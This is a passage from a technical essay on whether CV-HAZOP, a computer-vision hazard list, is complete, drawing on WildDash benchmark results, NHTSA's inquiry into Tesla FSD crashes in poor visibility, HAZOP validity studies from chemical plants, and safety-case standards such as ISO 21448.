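KITTI gave the most erratic results because its reference depths came from a laser scanner, which supplied a value for only 45.7% of the pixels in the whole images and 37.0% of those in the outlined areas. Reflections, glass and very dark surfaces can make both the scanner and the stereo programs fail. The team could count errors only where the scanner had worked, so it probably missed many of the worst ones. A hazard that always made both fail would never appear in such an error count.

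### Why most errors could still lie elsewhere

The experiment supports the correctness of the list as a whole but doesn't confirm every entry, because the test pools all the hazards and a harmless one could go unnoticed.

It says much less about completeness. An outlined area can have a high error rate and still contain few of the errors, if it is small:

share of errors inside the outlines = share of pixels inside the outlines × (error rate inside / error rate in the whole image)

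The team doesn't report how much of the images the outlines covered, so readers can't calculate what share of the errors fell inside them. If the outlines covered 10% of the pixels, the table's ratios of 1.07 to 2.31 would put between 11% and 23% of the errors inside them.

As an invented example, suppose a program is twice as likely to be wrong inside the outlines as outside:

| Area | Pixels | Error rate | Wrong pixels |
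|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the outlines | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Outside | 900,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| Whole images | 1,000,000 | 11% | 110,000 |

The ratio is 20 / 11, or about 1.8, which is well within the published range. But 82% of the errors lie outside the outlines. Inside them, the program would have got about 10,000 pixels wrong anyway at the ordinary error rate of 10%, so the hazards account for only the other 10,000 errors there, or 9% of all errors.

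The 90,000 errors outside the outlines could have either listed or unlisted causes. The AIT evaluators had to outline each hazard only once per dataset, so if ten images showed a blank wall, nine of the walls could have remained unmarked. The published outlines are therefore not enough to work out how many errors have unlisted causes.

### Hazard images and difficult images

In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel and colleagues made a similar comparison with whole images. Analysts had used the shorter stereo checklist to find images with hazards in five groups of datasets. After the team removed disputed cases, 13 to 16 images per group remained. The team ran eight stereo programs and sorted all the images into classes by the share of pixels with an error of more than four pixels. That share was under 5% in the easiest class and at least half in the hardest.

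Images with hazards fell into the two hardest classes more often, and into the two easiest less often, than images in the datasets as a whole. Zendel and colleagues report this trend for every program and every dataset, but they show it in bar charts without a correlation coefficient or a significance test.

How the analysts chose images explains part of the trend. If no image showed a hazard on its own, they were to take the one where it was strongest and affected the largest area. An image with the thickest fog in the dataset is likely to be difficult, but it shows little about the effect of ordinary fog.

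Many difficult images may also have no marked hazard. Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film, has 1,064 images with reference depths, and 13 of them are marked with a hazard. If only 5% of the 1,064 were difficult, that would be 53 images, at least 40 of them unmarked. Some of the unmarked images could show the same hazards as the marked ones, since neighbouring frames of a film look alike.

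Zendel and colleagues also found that the marked images separated good programs from bad ones about as well as the same number of random images did, and concluded that the challenging images are a representative subset of a dataset. This is useful for ranking programs with fewer images. But two sets of images can produce the same ranking even if the programs fail on them for different reasons, so the matching result doesn't show that the marked hazards represent all the causes of failure.

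### What WildDash measured for each hazard

WildDash allows a finer comparison because it rates each of its ten hazard groups as absent, slight or severe. In 2018 its makers tested a network that labels every pixel with a class, and scored it by mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the area that both the network and the reference assign to the class by the area that either assigns to it. The score is the average over all classes, and a perfect score is 100.

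They then calculated an impact for each group, and the published values fit this formula:

impact = 1 − (lower of the slight and severe scores) / (higher of the absent and slight scores)

For overexposure, that is 1 − 17.0 / 32.2, or 47%. In 2022, researchers at AIT repeated the measurement on WildDash 2, a much larger set, with a network that also separates individual cars and people. Zendel reprints both sets of results:

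| Hazard group | Score, absent | Score, slight | Score, severe | Impact, 2018 | Impact, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 47% | 16% |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 34% | 28% |
| Own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 32% | 9% |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 17% | 23% |
| Lens distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 15% | 0% |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 12% | 29% |
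| Unusual vehicles and clothing | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 9% | 12% |
| Covered road | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 8% | 47% |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 5% | 3% |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 3% | 30% |

The 2018 and 2022 results differ sharply. Particles and covered roads were among the least harmful groups in 2018 and the two most harmful in 2022, while overexposure went from most harmful to sixth. The first benchmark had only 141 ordinary test images, so the severe groups were small. Its makers also suspected that combining fog and heavy rain with light snowfall had made the result for particles less clear. In 2022 the differences were significant at the 5% level for seven of the ten groups. The exceptions were lens distortion, unusual vehicles and clothing, and the bonnet.

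A hazard's impact depends on the network as well as the images. When the researchers trained their 2022 network further on a mixture that included 3,618 WildDash 2 images, the impact of covered roads fell from 47% to 21% and that of particles from 30% to 15%. An engineer therefore can't use impact figures from one system to estimate how much a missing hazard would matter in another.

These results are good evidence that several of the groups are real hazards for learned networks. But no single group explains much of the network's drop in score on the test images. The 2018 network scored 52.3 on images from Mapillary Vistas, the worldwide collection of street scenes it was trained on, and 29.8 on the WildDash test images. Leaving out all images with a given hazard raised the WildDash score to at most 32.9. Several groups together might explain much of the 22.5-point gap, but the published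 results don't include a score for images with none of the ten hazards.

Part of the gap comes from a network's training rather than the scene. The WildDash paper compares two networks of the same type, one trained on about 3,500 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of Central European cities, and the other on a similar number from Mapillary Vistas. On the same WildDash test images, the first scored 15.4 and the second 27.4. The hazards were the same for both, so the 12-point difference came from training. Some of it may reflect exposure to more hazards in training, since Mapillary Vistas is more varied. The rest would come from unfamiliar streets, vehicles and cameras, which an analyst is unlikely to think of as hazards.

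### Starting from the errors

None of the papers that Zendel reprints includes the converse test of collecting a program's errors and looking for their causes on the hazard list. At ten minutes per error, two annotators could each check 200 errors in only about 33 hours.

The tester would begin with images recorded at random within the ODD. WildDash wouldn't be suitable because its makers chose many of the images to show hazards on the list, which would make the list look more complete than it is.

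Next, the tester should collect the worst errors, grouping neighbouring wrong pixels into one error and ranking the errors by their possible consequences, since a missed child at the kerb may take up fewer pixels than a harmless mistake in the sky. Zendel and colleagues considered a related shortcut, looking for hazards in a dataset's most difficult images. They warned that this could cause "a huge bias toward the evaluation metric used" and repeat redundancies in the data. A tester can reduce both problems by taking only a few errors from each scene and adding a random sample of milder ones.

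Two annotators who have never seen the hazard list then separately describe the cause of each error. They need to be able to answer that they see no cause or that the reference label is wrong. They will need the second answer for some errors. The WildDash 2 paper reports that Mapillary Vistas, whose rules class pickups as trucks, has 2,654 pickups labelled as cars and only 33 as trucks. A network that followed the rules would be marked wrong on nearly every pickup, though no hazard in the scene would be the cause.

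Two other people match the descriptions to the hazard list, separating clean matches from loose ones as in a check against the literature. The main result is the share of explained errors whose cause is not on the list.

Suppose, as another invented example, that the annotators agree on a cause for 150 of the 200 errors and that 14 of these causes are not on the list. The unlisted share is 14 / 150, or 9%, with a 95% range of about 6% to 15%. The 50 errors without an agreed cause add uncertainty. If all of them had unlisted causes, the list would miss the causes of 64 of the 200 errors, or 32%. Whatever the true share is, each of the 14 descriptions can become a new entry.

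People who look for a cause tend to find one, though. The list has more than 900 entries, so nearly every street scene contains at least one, such as a shadow, a reflection or a partly hidden car. The tester can measure this tendency by first showing the annotators a mixture of areas with and without errors, without saying which are which. If they name glare in 30% of the areas with errors and 28% of the others, glare explains almost none of the errors.

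The tester can also remove the suspected cause and run the program again. If the program still reports a person after someone paints over the photograph on the van, the photograph wasn't the cause. This is easy for a photograph and hard for fog, but it is the only step that directly tests whether the hazard produced the error.

### Searching for weak spots automatically

The AIT researchers have automated part of the search for hazards. Using WildDash 2, they trained ten programs to estimate how severe each hazard group is in an image. For six of the groups, this cut the work of finding interesting images to about a tenth. But the programs can find only hazards that are already on the list. The program for unusual vehicles and clothing flagged only eight of the 64 images that showed any. It was still right for 94% of the images, mostly because few images show anything unusual.

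Slice discovery looks, without needing a hazard list, for slices, which are groups of images that have something in common and on which a program does unusually badly. Typically, a second network turns each image into a long row of numbers, with similar rows for similar images. A search program then looks for groups of similar images with many errors, and a person or a language model describes what the images in each group share. Finally, someone collects new images that fit the description and checks that errors are frequent there too. This check is essential because a search through 1,000 groups with no real weakness would still produce about 50 that looked significant at the 5% level.

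Some of the groups would match existing entries well. Images that share low sun, fog or motion blur look alike, so a search is likely to find them if the program handles them badly. Other groups would have no entry. WildDash did a simple version of this by hand, sorting its images by surroundings. Its network scored 31.3 in cities, 24.5 on motorways and 19.6 in tunnels. Darkness and uniform walls are on the hazard list and partly explain the tunnel score. An ordinary motorway in daylight isn't a deviation, so a guideword wouldn't prompt it. About 90% of the images in Mapillary Vistas show urban scenes, so a lack of training images is the more likely cause of the lower motorway score.

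The failures that Padusinski and colleagues described, such as missing people in front of a park or people shorter than 1.70 metres, are of the same type. An automatic search might find the park failure, because the park fills much of the picture. It would be less likely to find the height failure, because images of short and tall people otherwise differ little. A developer who knows the heights could compare the error rates for the two groups.

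Rare hazards are the main weakness of the automatic search. Suppose a program normally fails on 10% of images but on 30% of those with a particular hazard. After allowing for a search through 500 groups, a tester would need roughly 60 images with the hazard to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the hazard occurs in one image in 10,000, the tester would need about 600,000 images with reference labels. An analyst who thinks of the hazard while working through the guidewords can stage and photograph it in an afternoon.

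## What do failures in the field show about the list?

Failures of cars in service are a more independent check on a hazard list than test images are, because a car meets whatever is on the road, while test images contain only what somebody chose to photograph. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues promised to update CV-HAZOP with lessons from systems already in use.

Zendel's team doesn't seem to have published a review of failures in the field. His thesis summarises the four papers that came out of the work up to 2022, all of which used image datasets. None of the summaries mentions crashes, complaints or other failures of a system in operation. AIT or an industrial partner could still have done such a review privately, or published one outside the thesis.

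### How to review a list against incidents

The reviewer freezes the list by saving a dated copy that nobody may edit until the review is over. Otherwise, someone could read about a crash, add an entry, and count the crash as a match. If the reviewer freezes the 2015 version of CV-HAZOP, they could test it against any camera failure since then. The reviewer should also freeze the task-specific list and the record of which hazards had test images.

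Next, the reviewer gathers incidents by a rule set in advance, such as every crash, false emergency braking and driver takeover in a fleet over six months. The incidents must have happened or come to light after the freeze. A crash from 2014 that a manufacturer disclosed in 2017 would qualify, because the analysts probably couldn't have known about it. The rule must not name any hazards, since a reviewer who searches crash reports for "fog" and "glare" will mostly find incidents involving fog and glare.

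Two coders who didn't write the list then work separately. Each studies the logs and images, writes down the cause, and only then opens the list and assigns the incident to an entry or to "none", using the same matching rules as in a literature check. They also need a category for incidents whose cause is unknown. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes one such incident, in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with the driving software on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on at the moment of impact. The flares and emergency lights may have interfered with the cameras' perception, or the crash may have had a cause unrelated to the cameras.

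The reviewer also reports how often the coders agreed. Suppose two coders sort 60 incidents. They agree that 50 match an entry on the list and that four don't, and they disagree on six, three in each direction. That is 90% agreement, but two coders who each called 53 of the 60 a match would agree on about 79% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.51. Between 7% and 17% of the incidents have an unlisted cause, depending on who is right about the six.

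### What investigators found in Williston and Tempe

In May 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver assistance drove into the side of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla suggested soon afterwards that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. A coder with only this explanation could choose the list's entry for an object without texture, but the match would be loose because the problem Tesla described also depended on the sky behind the trailer.

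The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, instead attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on the automation. It also found that the car's system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. A lorry seen from the side is ordinary traffic, so the guidewords wouldn't prompt an analyst to list it. The closest entry is probably number 1350, "Models are incomplete", which is too vague to have helped.

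In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Entry 0 covers a scene with almost no light, but darkness alone doesn't explain the crash. The car also had radar and a laser scanner, and the NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict her path correctly. Uber's design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to step in, was looking at her phone.

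Entry 0 therefore describes a condition that was present but not the cause. An analyst could have listed a person pushing a bicycle as an unusual combination of objects, and a test image of one might have exposed the wrong classification. Predicting where she would walk, though, is arguably outside computer vision. A reviewer would have to decide before starting whether failures like this count, because excluding them only after seeing that they match no entry would make the list look more complete than it is.

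### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

The most relevant official inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver assistance system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

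In the crashes the regulator reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The regulator names glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog and dust. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in similar conditions where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The general list had covered these conditions for years. It has entries for fog (183) and for moving particles (271), which would fit blowing dust. For glare, it has an entry for lens reflections (46), and the WildDash team had a group for overexposure. A coder would probably find at least a loose match for each condition NHTSA names.

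But this is not evidence of completeness, because NHTSA selected only crashes that happened in reduced visibility. Nearly all nine would match an entry in any list that covers fog, dust and glare. The inquiry would have excluded a clear-weather crash in which the software mistook a picture on a van for a person.

NHTSA has since moved the inquiry to its second stage, an engineering analysis, and estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2,410,002 in the first stage. The engineering analysis was still under way when Digital Trends wrote about the Fairfield crash in October 2026.

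### Listed hazards that nobody tests

A match shows that somebody had written the hazard down. It doesn't show that a tester would have photographed it, or that the manufacturer would have acted on the result. The coders can separate these cases if they have the frozen task-specific list and the test records:

| Coders' finding | What happened | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| On no list | The analysts missed the hazard | The model, the guidewords or the choice of analysts |
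| On the general list only | Experts deleted it for this application | The deletions |
| On the task-specific list, with no test image | Testers knew of it but didn't test it | The test dataset |
| Tested, and the system passed | The test was too mild or measured the wrong thing | The test |
| Tested, and the system failed | The manufacturer released the system anyway | The decision to release |

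Only the first row is evidence of a gap in the general list. The second is evidence of a gap in the task-specific list, and even a complete list would not have prevented the incidents in the other three.

The nine Tesla crashes almost certainly belong in the last three rows. Tesla began deploying software to detect a degraded camera view when it started to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, so its engineers knew that the view could degrade. Which row applies depends on what they tested. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks for any validation in reduced visibility before and after the switch to cameras alone. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers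 relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system.

NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to detect when its own view is poor and warn the driver. A tester could photograph glare, run the program and count the cars it missed without learning anything about this defect. To test for it, Zendel recommends negative test cases, which are inputs so bad that the correct response is to report a failure. He points out that ordinary tests reward a program for guessing, since an improbable guess can only score better than reporting failure. The WildDash benchmark includes negative tests. For a driver assistance system, the test would also have to measure how many seconds of warning the driver gets.

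Even a fix aimed at a known hazard may be only partly effective. Tesla began updating its detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. It probably would not have affected the other six, which all happened in conditions that an engineer could have named without a hazard list.

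### What 60 matches would prove

Suppose a reviewer collects 60 independent failures and the coders match every one to an entry. The unseen share could still be above zero, because 60 failures may simply not have included an unlisted hazard. If the unseen share is *p*, the chance that all 60 failures are on the list is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

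(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

When the list covers all *n* failures, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 60 failures, the limit is 5%. To lower it to 1%, the reviewer would need about 300 failures, all covered by the list. If one of the 60 falls outside the list, the limit rises to about 8%, and with two it is about 10%.

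The shortcut is too rough for only nine failures, and the exact formula gives 28%. That would be the limit for the Tesla crashes if NHTSA had picked them at random from all of FSD's failures and every one had matched the list.

The 5% limit holds only if the coders match correctly, the 60 failures are a fair and independent sample, and the conditions stay the same.

### Why the true limit is usually higher

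Coders who know how an incident ended find it easy to see an entry that "predicted" it, as with entry 0 and the Tempe crash. Suppose they match an unlisted failure to some entry by mistake in half of all cases. An unlisted failure then has only half the chance of showing up as a miss, so the limit doubles to 10%. If they do so in 80% of cases, it is 25%. The general formula is:

upper limit ≈ 3 / (*n* × (1 − share of unlisted failures matched by mistake))

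A reviewer can estimate the share of mistaken matches by deleting entries from a copy of the list, as in a literature check.

Failures that nobody reports are harder to correct for. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla's report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 reached the regulator seven months later, on 27 June 2024. Even reported crashes may be of little use to a reviewer. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported on filings about three more deaths in the US and questioned what the public can learn from partly redacted federal records.

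Field reports probably understate the share of failures that come from unlisted hazards, because drivers are less likely to report them. A driver who crashes in fog knows what to report, and an engineer has a label for it, but a driver whose car brakes for a photograph on a bus may just drive on. Suppose a listed failure is four times as likely to be reported as an unlisted one. If 5 in 100 reports are unlisted, there are 20 unlisted failures for every 95 listed ones, so the unlisted share is 20/115, or 17%.

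Failures also tend to come in clusters, because cars with the same software on the same stretch of road will fail in the same way every sunny evening. If the 60 incidents are 12 groups of five near-identical ones, *n* is closer to 12 than to 60, and the limit is about 22%. The nine Tesla crashes all involved one company's software in similar conditions. The reviewer should therefore count groups rather than incidents, and take cases from several manufacturers where possible.

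Finally, the ODD and the system change while the reviewer is collecting failures. Cars that Tesla built with radar failed somewhat differently from those with cameras alone, so incidents from before mid-2021 are weak evidence about the current cars. If only 20 of the 60 failures come from the current hardware and ODD, the limit is about 14%. A manufacturer that launches its service in a new country has to start counting again there, since the buses, road signs and weather may differ.

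### How HAZOP fared in chemical plants

In the process industries, researchers have compared hazard analyses with real accidents for decades. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis in the Chemical Industry*, complained that critics called the analyses incomplete although there had been little scientific evaluation of them, and proposed measuring their reliability, validity and coverage. An earlier Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, examined HAZOP by having analysts study the same object in parallel and by comparing its results with those of other methods. The dissertation uses "coverage" to mean how much of its intended scope an analysis covers, not how much a dataset covers.

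The closest precedent for a review of CV-HAZOP is *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods*, which assessed HAZOP, action error analysis, failure mode and effect analysis, and a tree-structured management checklist. The researchers collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They treated these 69 descriptions as evidence of what contributes to accidents, and judged which contributors the methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant. The total validity was 0.55, so the four methods would have missed nearly half of the contributors.

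If 0.55 is the share of contributors that at least one of the methods would have found, HAZOP's own share can't be higher. The judges knew what had happened when they decided what an analyst would have found, which probably made the figure too high. But some contributors may have been management failures that HAZOP isn't meant to find. A camera list has a narrower subject than a chemical plant, so its share could well be higher, but nobody has measured it.

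Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* studied the completeness of a risk analysis procedure as a chemical plant was built and then operated. Engineers could do the same with a camera system by drawing up the hazard list during development and checking it against each problem that turns up in the first years of service.

American evidence comes mostly from the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates serious chemical accidents. US rules require companies to do a process hazard analysis for some processes with very dangerous chemicals, and they can use HAZOP or similar methods to do it. *Process Safety Incidents* (Baybutt, 2016) covers 80 incidents, 68 of them from completed CSB investigations. Baybutt found deficiencies in every analysis that had been done, including missed incidents and safeguards that were too general.

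Baybutt's "every case" covers only incidents that happened. If an analysis led a company to fit a relief valve in time, there was no accident to investigate, so his sample can't give the share of hazards that the analyses caught. Investigators who know the outcome will also find something to criticise in almost any analysis.

His figures are more useful for finding where the analyses fell short. Non-routine operations, such as starting up or repairing a plant, were an issue in 62% of the CSB incidents, more than any other topic. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, says that 70–80% of major accidents happen during such operations, and that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited don't cover them adequately.

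The same consultancy had two equally expert teams analyse the same unit at several sites. Each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If each had found 100 scenarios, with 95 in common, they would have found 105 between them, and the tagged-animal formula would estimate a total of 105.3. Yet both teams could have missed most of the major accidents if they had considered only normal operation. The 5% figure comes from an undated account by a firm that sells HAZOPs, and the account gives no details of the experiments.

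Some accidents happen even though the hazard is in the analysis. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) draws on CSB cases and attributes them to misapplied methods that left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". Companies can also mishandle detected hazards after the analysis. The ten common failings in *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, include poor hazard identification and companies' failure to follow up recommendations or improper rejection of them. The consultancy also says that when a team does a HAZOP well, the accidents that still occur can be found in its report.

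Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues more basically that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because plants now depend so much on computers. She is arguing for her own systems-based method and doesn't count missed hazards. Her objection still fits the Tesla crashes quite well, because NHTSA suspects that the drivers didn't know the software could no longer see properly. CV-HAZOP's model ends with the vision algorithm, so it leaves out the driver.

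The finding about non-routine operations is the easiest to apply to cameras. For a car, such operations might include the first minutes with a frosted windscreen, the first drive after a garage replaces the windscreen in front of the camera, or a road closure where officers direct traffic by hand. A reviewer could record the operating mode with every incident. If most of the incidents coded "none" come from one mode, analysts should examine that mode before adding more guidewords.

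## Can a completeness argument support a safety claim?

A manufacturer usually reviews its hazard list to help show itself, and often a regulator, that the car is safe enough to sell. It usually does this in a document called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

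In a safety case for a car that relies on cameras, the hazard list would appear roughly in the middle of this chain:

1. System claim: the car is acceptably safe within its ODD.
2. Perception claim: the camera system detects the road, vehicles and people well enough for the car to drive safely.
3. Identification claim: the team has identified the relevant visual hazards.
4. Treatment claim: the team has tested the system against each of these hazards, or has taken measures against it.
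5. Evidence: the list, the analysts' records, the test results and the field reports.

The treatment claim covers only the hazards on the list. If the list misses a hazard, the treatment claim can be true while the perception claim is false, and only someone who questions the identification claim would notice.

Dong and colleagues offer a template for such a safety case. They replace the vague claim that a system is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets a set of safety requirements, and add a side claim that a system meeting them is safe enough. To support the side claim, they say, the requirements must be "complete", by which they mean drawn from all the relevant sources, such as the hazard analysis, industry standards and the law. Requirements could be complete in this sense even if the hazard analysis missed half the hazards.

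Recent safety cases also depend on the hazard analysis they start from. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build a safety case for SimLingo, a program that drives a simulated car using camera images and plain-language instructions. Their procedure turns the results of HAZOP or a similar method into goals, breaks each goal into smaller ones, and looks for evidence to support the smallest. They use nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, to break down the goals about instructions. The procedure includes a step for refining the safety case, but none for finding situations that the hazard analysis missed.

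In their work on a driverless train, Schnitzer and colleagues used the ODD to derive six kinds of condition that the train's track detector must withstand, including sensor noise, bad weather and partly hidden track. They admit that it is difficult to claim these are complete, so they add a search for unknown conditions that degrade the detector. The search is meant to show "no unknown weaknesses", but they require only that the detector score above a threshold on the examples the search produced. A detector could meet that requirement because the search failed to find its weaknesses.

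### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers cars and other road vehicles, is the standard most directly relevant to visual hazards. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so some hazards may remain. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers first analyse what could trigger dangerous behaviour, where a guideword list is useful, and then evaluate the known scenarios.

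A separate clause on unknown scenarios requires validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the remaining risk. This clause would be unnecessary if ISO expected manufacturers to finish the list. Each hazard that analysts add moves some scenarios from the unknown areas to the known ones, but adding hazards doesn't measure the risk left in the unknown areas.

The manufacturer compares the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, which it has to specify. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, but ISO doesn't give a value for X. A criterion can also be qualitative. For example, a manufacturer could compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

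The earlier edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was written mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance and already had separate steps for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The 2022 edition extends to every level of automation and adds a clause on what manufacturers should do after release. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a related standard on test scenarios, includes an annex on constrained random testing, in which testers vary scenarios at random within set limits to find critical ones nobody knew about. The annex is for information only, so manufacturers can follow the standard without using it.

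ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, with recommendations such as redundancy and robustness testing. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that the specification treats the safety argument as work that continues throughout the system's life.

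According to Pavlitska and colleagues, UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, explicitly names the difficulties of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Loba and colleagues cite an interpretation in which UL 4600 has manufacturers build the product around the safety case, whereas many treat the safety case under ISO 26262 as something to finish just before release. The order matters because a team that collects its evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever it has. For example, a team with the CV-HAZOP list might carefully document how it handled the 947 entries and never ask which hazards its own car faces.

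AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems) helps engineers build a safety case for a learned component in six stages. In the second, they write requirements for the component's performance and for the range of conditions in which it must maintain it. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that AMLAS and ISO 21448 recognise the importance of robustness but don't specify how to identify the full range of degraded conditions. This is a fairly frank admission, since Richard Hawkins, one of the colleagues, is also the first author of AMLAS.

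On these accounts, none of the four documents requires a manufacturer to prove that its hazard list is complete. They call for a justified process and, in ISO 21448 at least, an estimate of the risk from what the process missed. According to Lee and colleagues, classical safety cases in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power relied partly on the stronger assumption that engineers had analysed all the hazards.

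### Three claims of rising strength

"The team has identified the relevant visual hazards" can mean at least three things, which need very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Arguments that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Process: the team made the list by a sound process | A record of every combination, the analysts' qualifications and separate notes, and a second review of deleted entries | Systematic construction and comparison between independent analysts |
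| Adequacy: the list is good enough for choosing tests within a stated ODD | An upper limit on the share of serious errors with unlisted causes, for errors sampled at random within the ODD | Mainly reviews of test errors and field failures, supported by saturation and literature checks |
| Exhaustiveness: the team has identified all hazards | Proof that no hazard lies outside the list | None |

The AIT team could support most of the process claim for its general list, because it published its guidewords and procedure. The claim would be harder to support for the task-specific stereo vision list, because the team described no second review of the 552 entries that the experts deleted. The process claim could also be true of a poor list, since careful analysts can share blind spots.

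The adequacy claim is about the world as well as the team, so later evidence can refute it. It must state an ODD, a task and a number. An assessor could check a claim such as "The list is adequate for testing pedestrian detection on motorways in daylight, and we are 95% confident that at most 5% of serious errors there have unlisted causes." Nobody has published the evidence needed to support such a claim about CV-HAZOP. The AIT team's experiments support only the weaker claim that a tester who uses the list to choose images will find real weaknesses.

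Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, avoid the difficulty by defining a dataset as adequate if it uncovers defects from every safety-critical class that engineers have identified. This standard is useful to a test team because the team can tell when it has met it. But it can't support the adequacy claim above, because a team that identified only two classes of defect could meet it easily.

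A claim that a hazard list is exhaustive fails as soon as anyone finds one unlisted hazard. Sampling can't establish the claim, because it never lowers the upper limit on the share of unseen hazards to zero. An entry as broad as "Models are incomplete" would make the claim true only trivially. The claim is most plausible for a setting like a closed robot cell with fixed lamps, where an engineer could list every object that ever enters. Even there, the engineer would have to assume that nobody leaves an unlisted object, such as a shiny tool, on the belt.

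### From an unseen share to a death rate

Suppose a team can show that hazards missing from its list make up 5% of a car's encounters with hazards. The list then covers 95% of the danger only if an encounter with an unlisted hazard is no more dangerous than one with a listed hazard. It will often be more dangerous, because the manufacturer has tested and improved the system for the listed ones.

Write *u* for the unseen share, and *r* for how many times more likely an encounter is to kill someone if the hazard is unlisted. If every death from a perception error follows an encounter with a hazard, then:

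share of deaths from unlisted hazards = *u* × *r* / (1 − *u* + *u* × *r*)

For an unseen share of 5%, this gives:

| Danger of an unlisted hazard relative to a listed one (*r*) | Share of deaths from unlisted hazards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 100 | 84% |

As a manufacturer handles the listed hazards better, *r* grows. The same 5% gap can therefore account for few of the deaths caused by an early version of a car and most of those caused by a later, safer one. The unseen share can also be far smaller when calculated from encounters than from failures, because the failures already include the effect of *r*.

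Whether the gap is tolerable depends on the absolute rate. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk in the ODD. As an indicative figure, it gives one death per 10 million hours of operation. The following invented car meets ten hazards an hour:

| Hazards | Encounters per hour | Chance of a serious perception error | Chance that the error kills someone | Deaths per 10 million hours |
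|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 9.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Unlisted | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.00 |
| All | 10 | | | 5.95 |

If the safety case includes only listed hazards, the car's death rate is slightly below the European figure. With unlisted hazards included, the rate is six times that figure. The actual allowance for perception is smaller than the European figure, because planning errors, brake failures and other drivers also cause deaths.

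The total would fall to about 2 deaths per 10 million hours if the unseen share were 1%, and to about 1.1 if it were 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the unseen share is below 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 independent encounters, all of them with listed hazards. At ten encounters an hour, this would take only 300 hours of driving, but someone would have to recognise and classify every hazard correctly.

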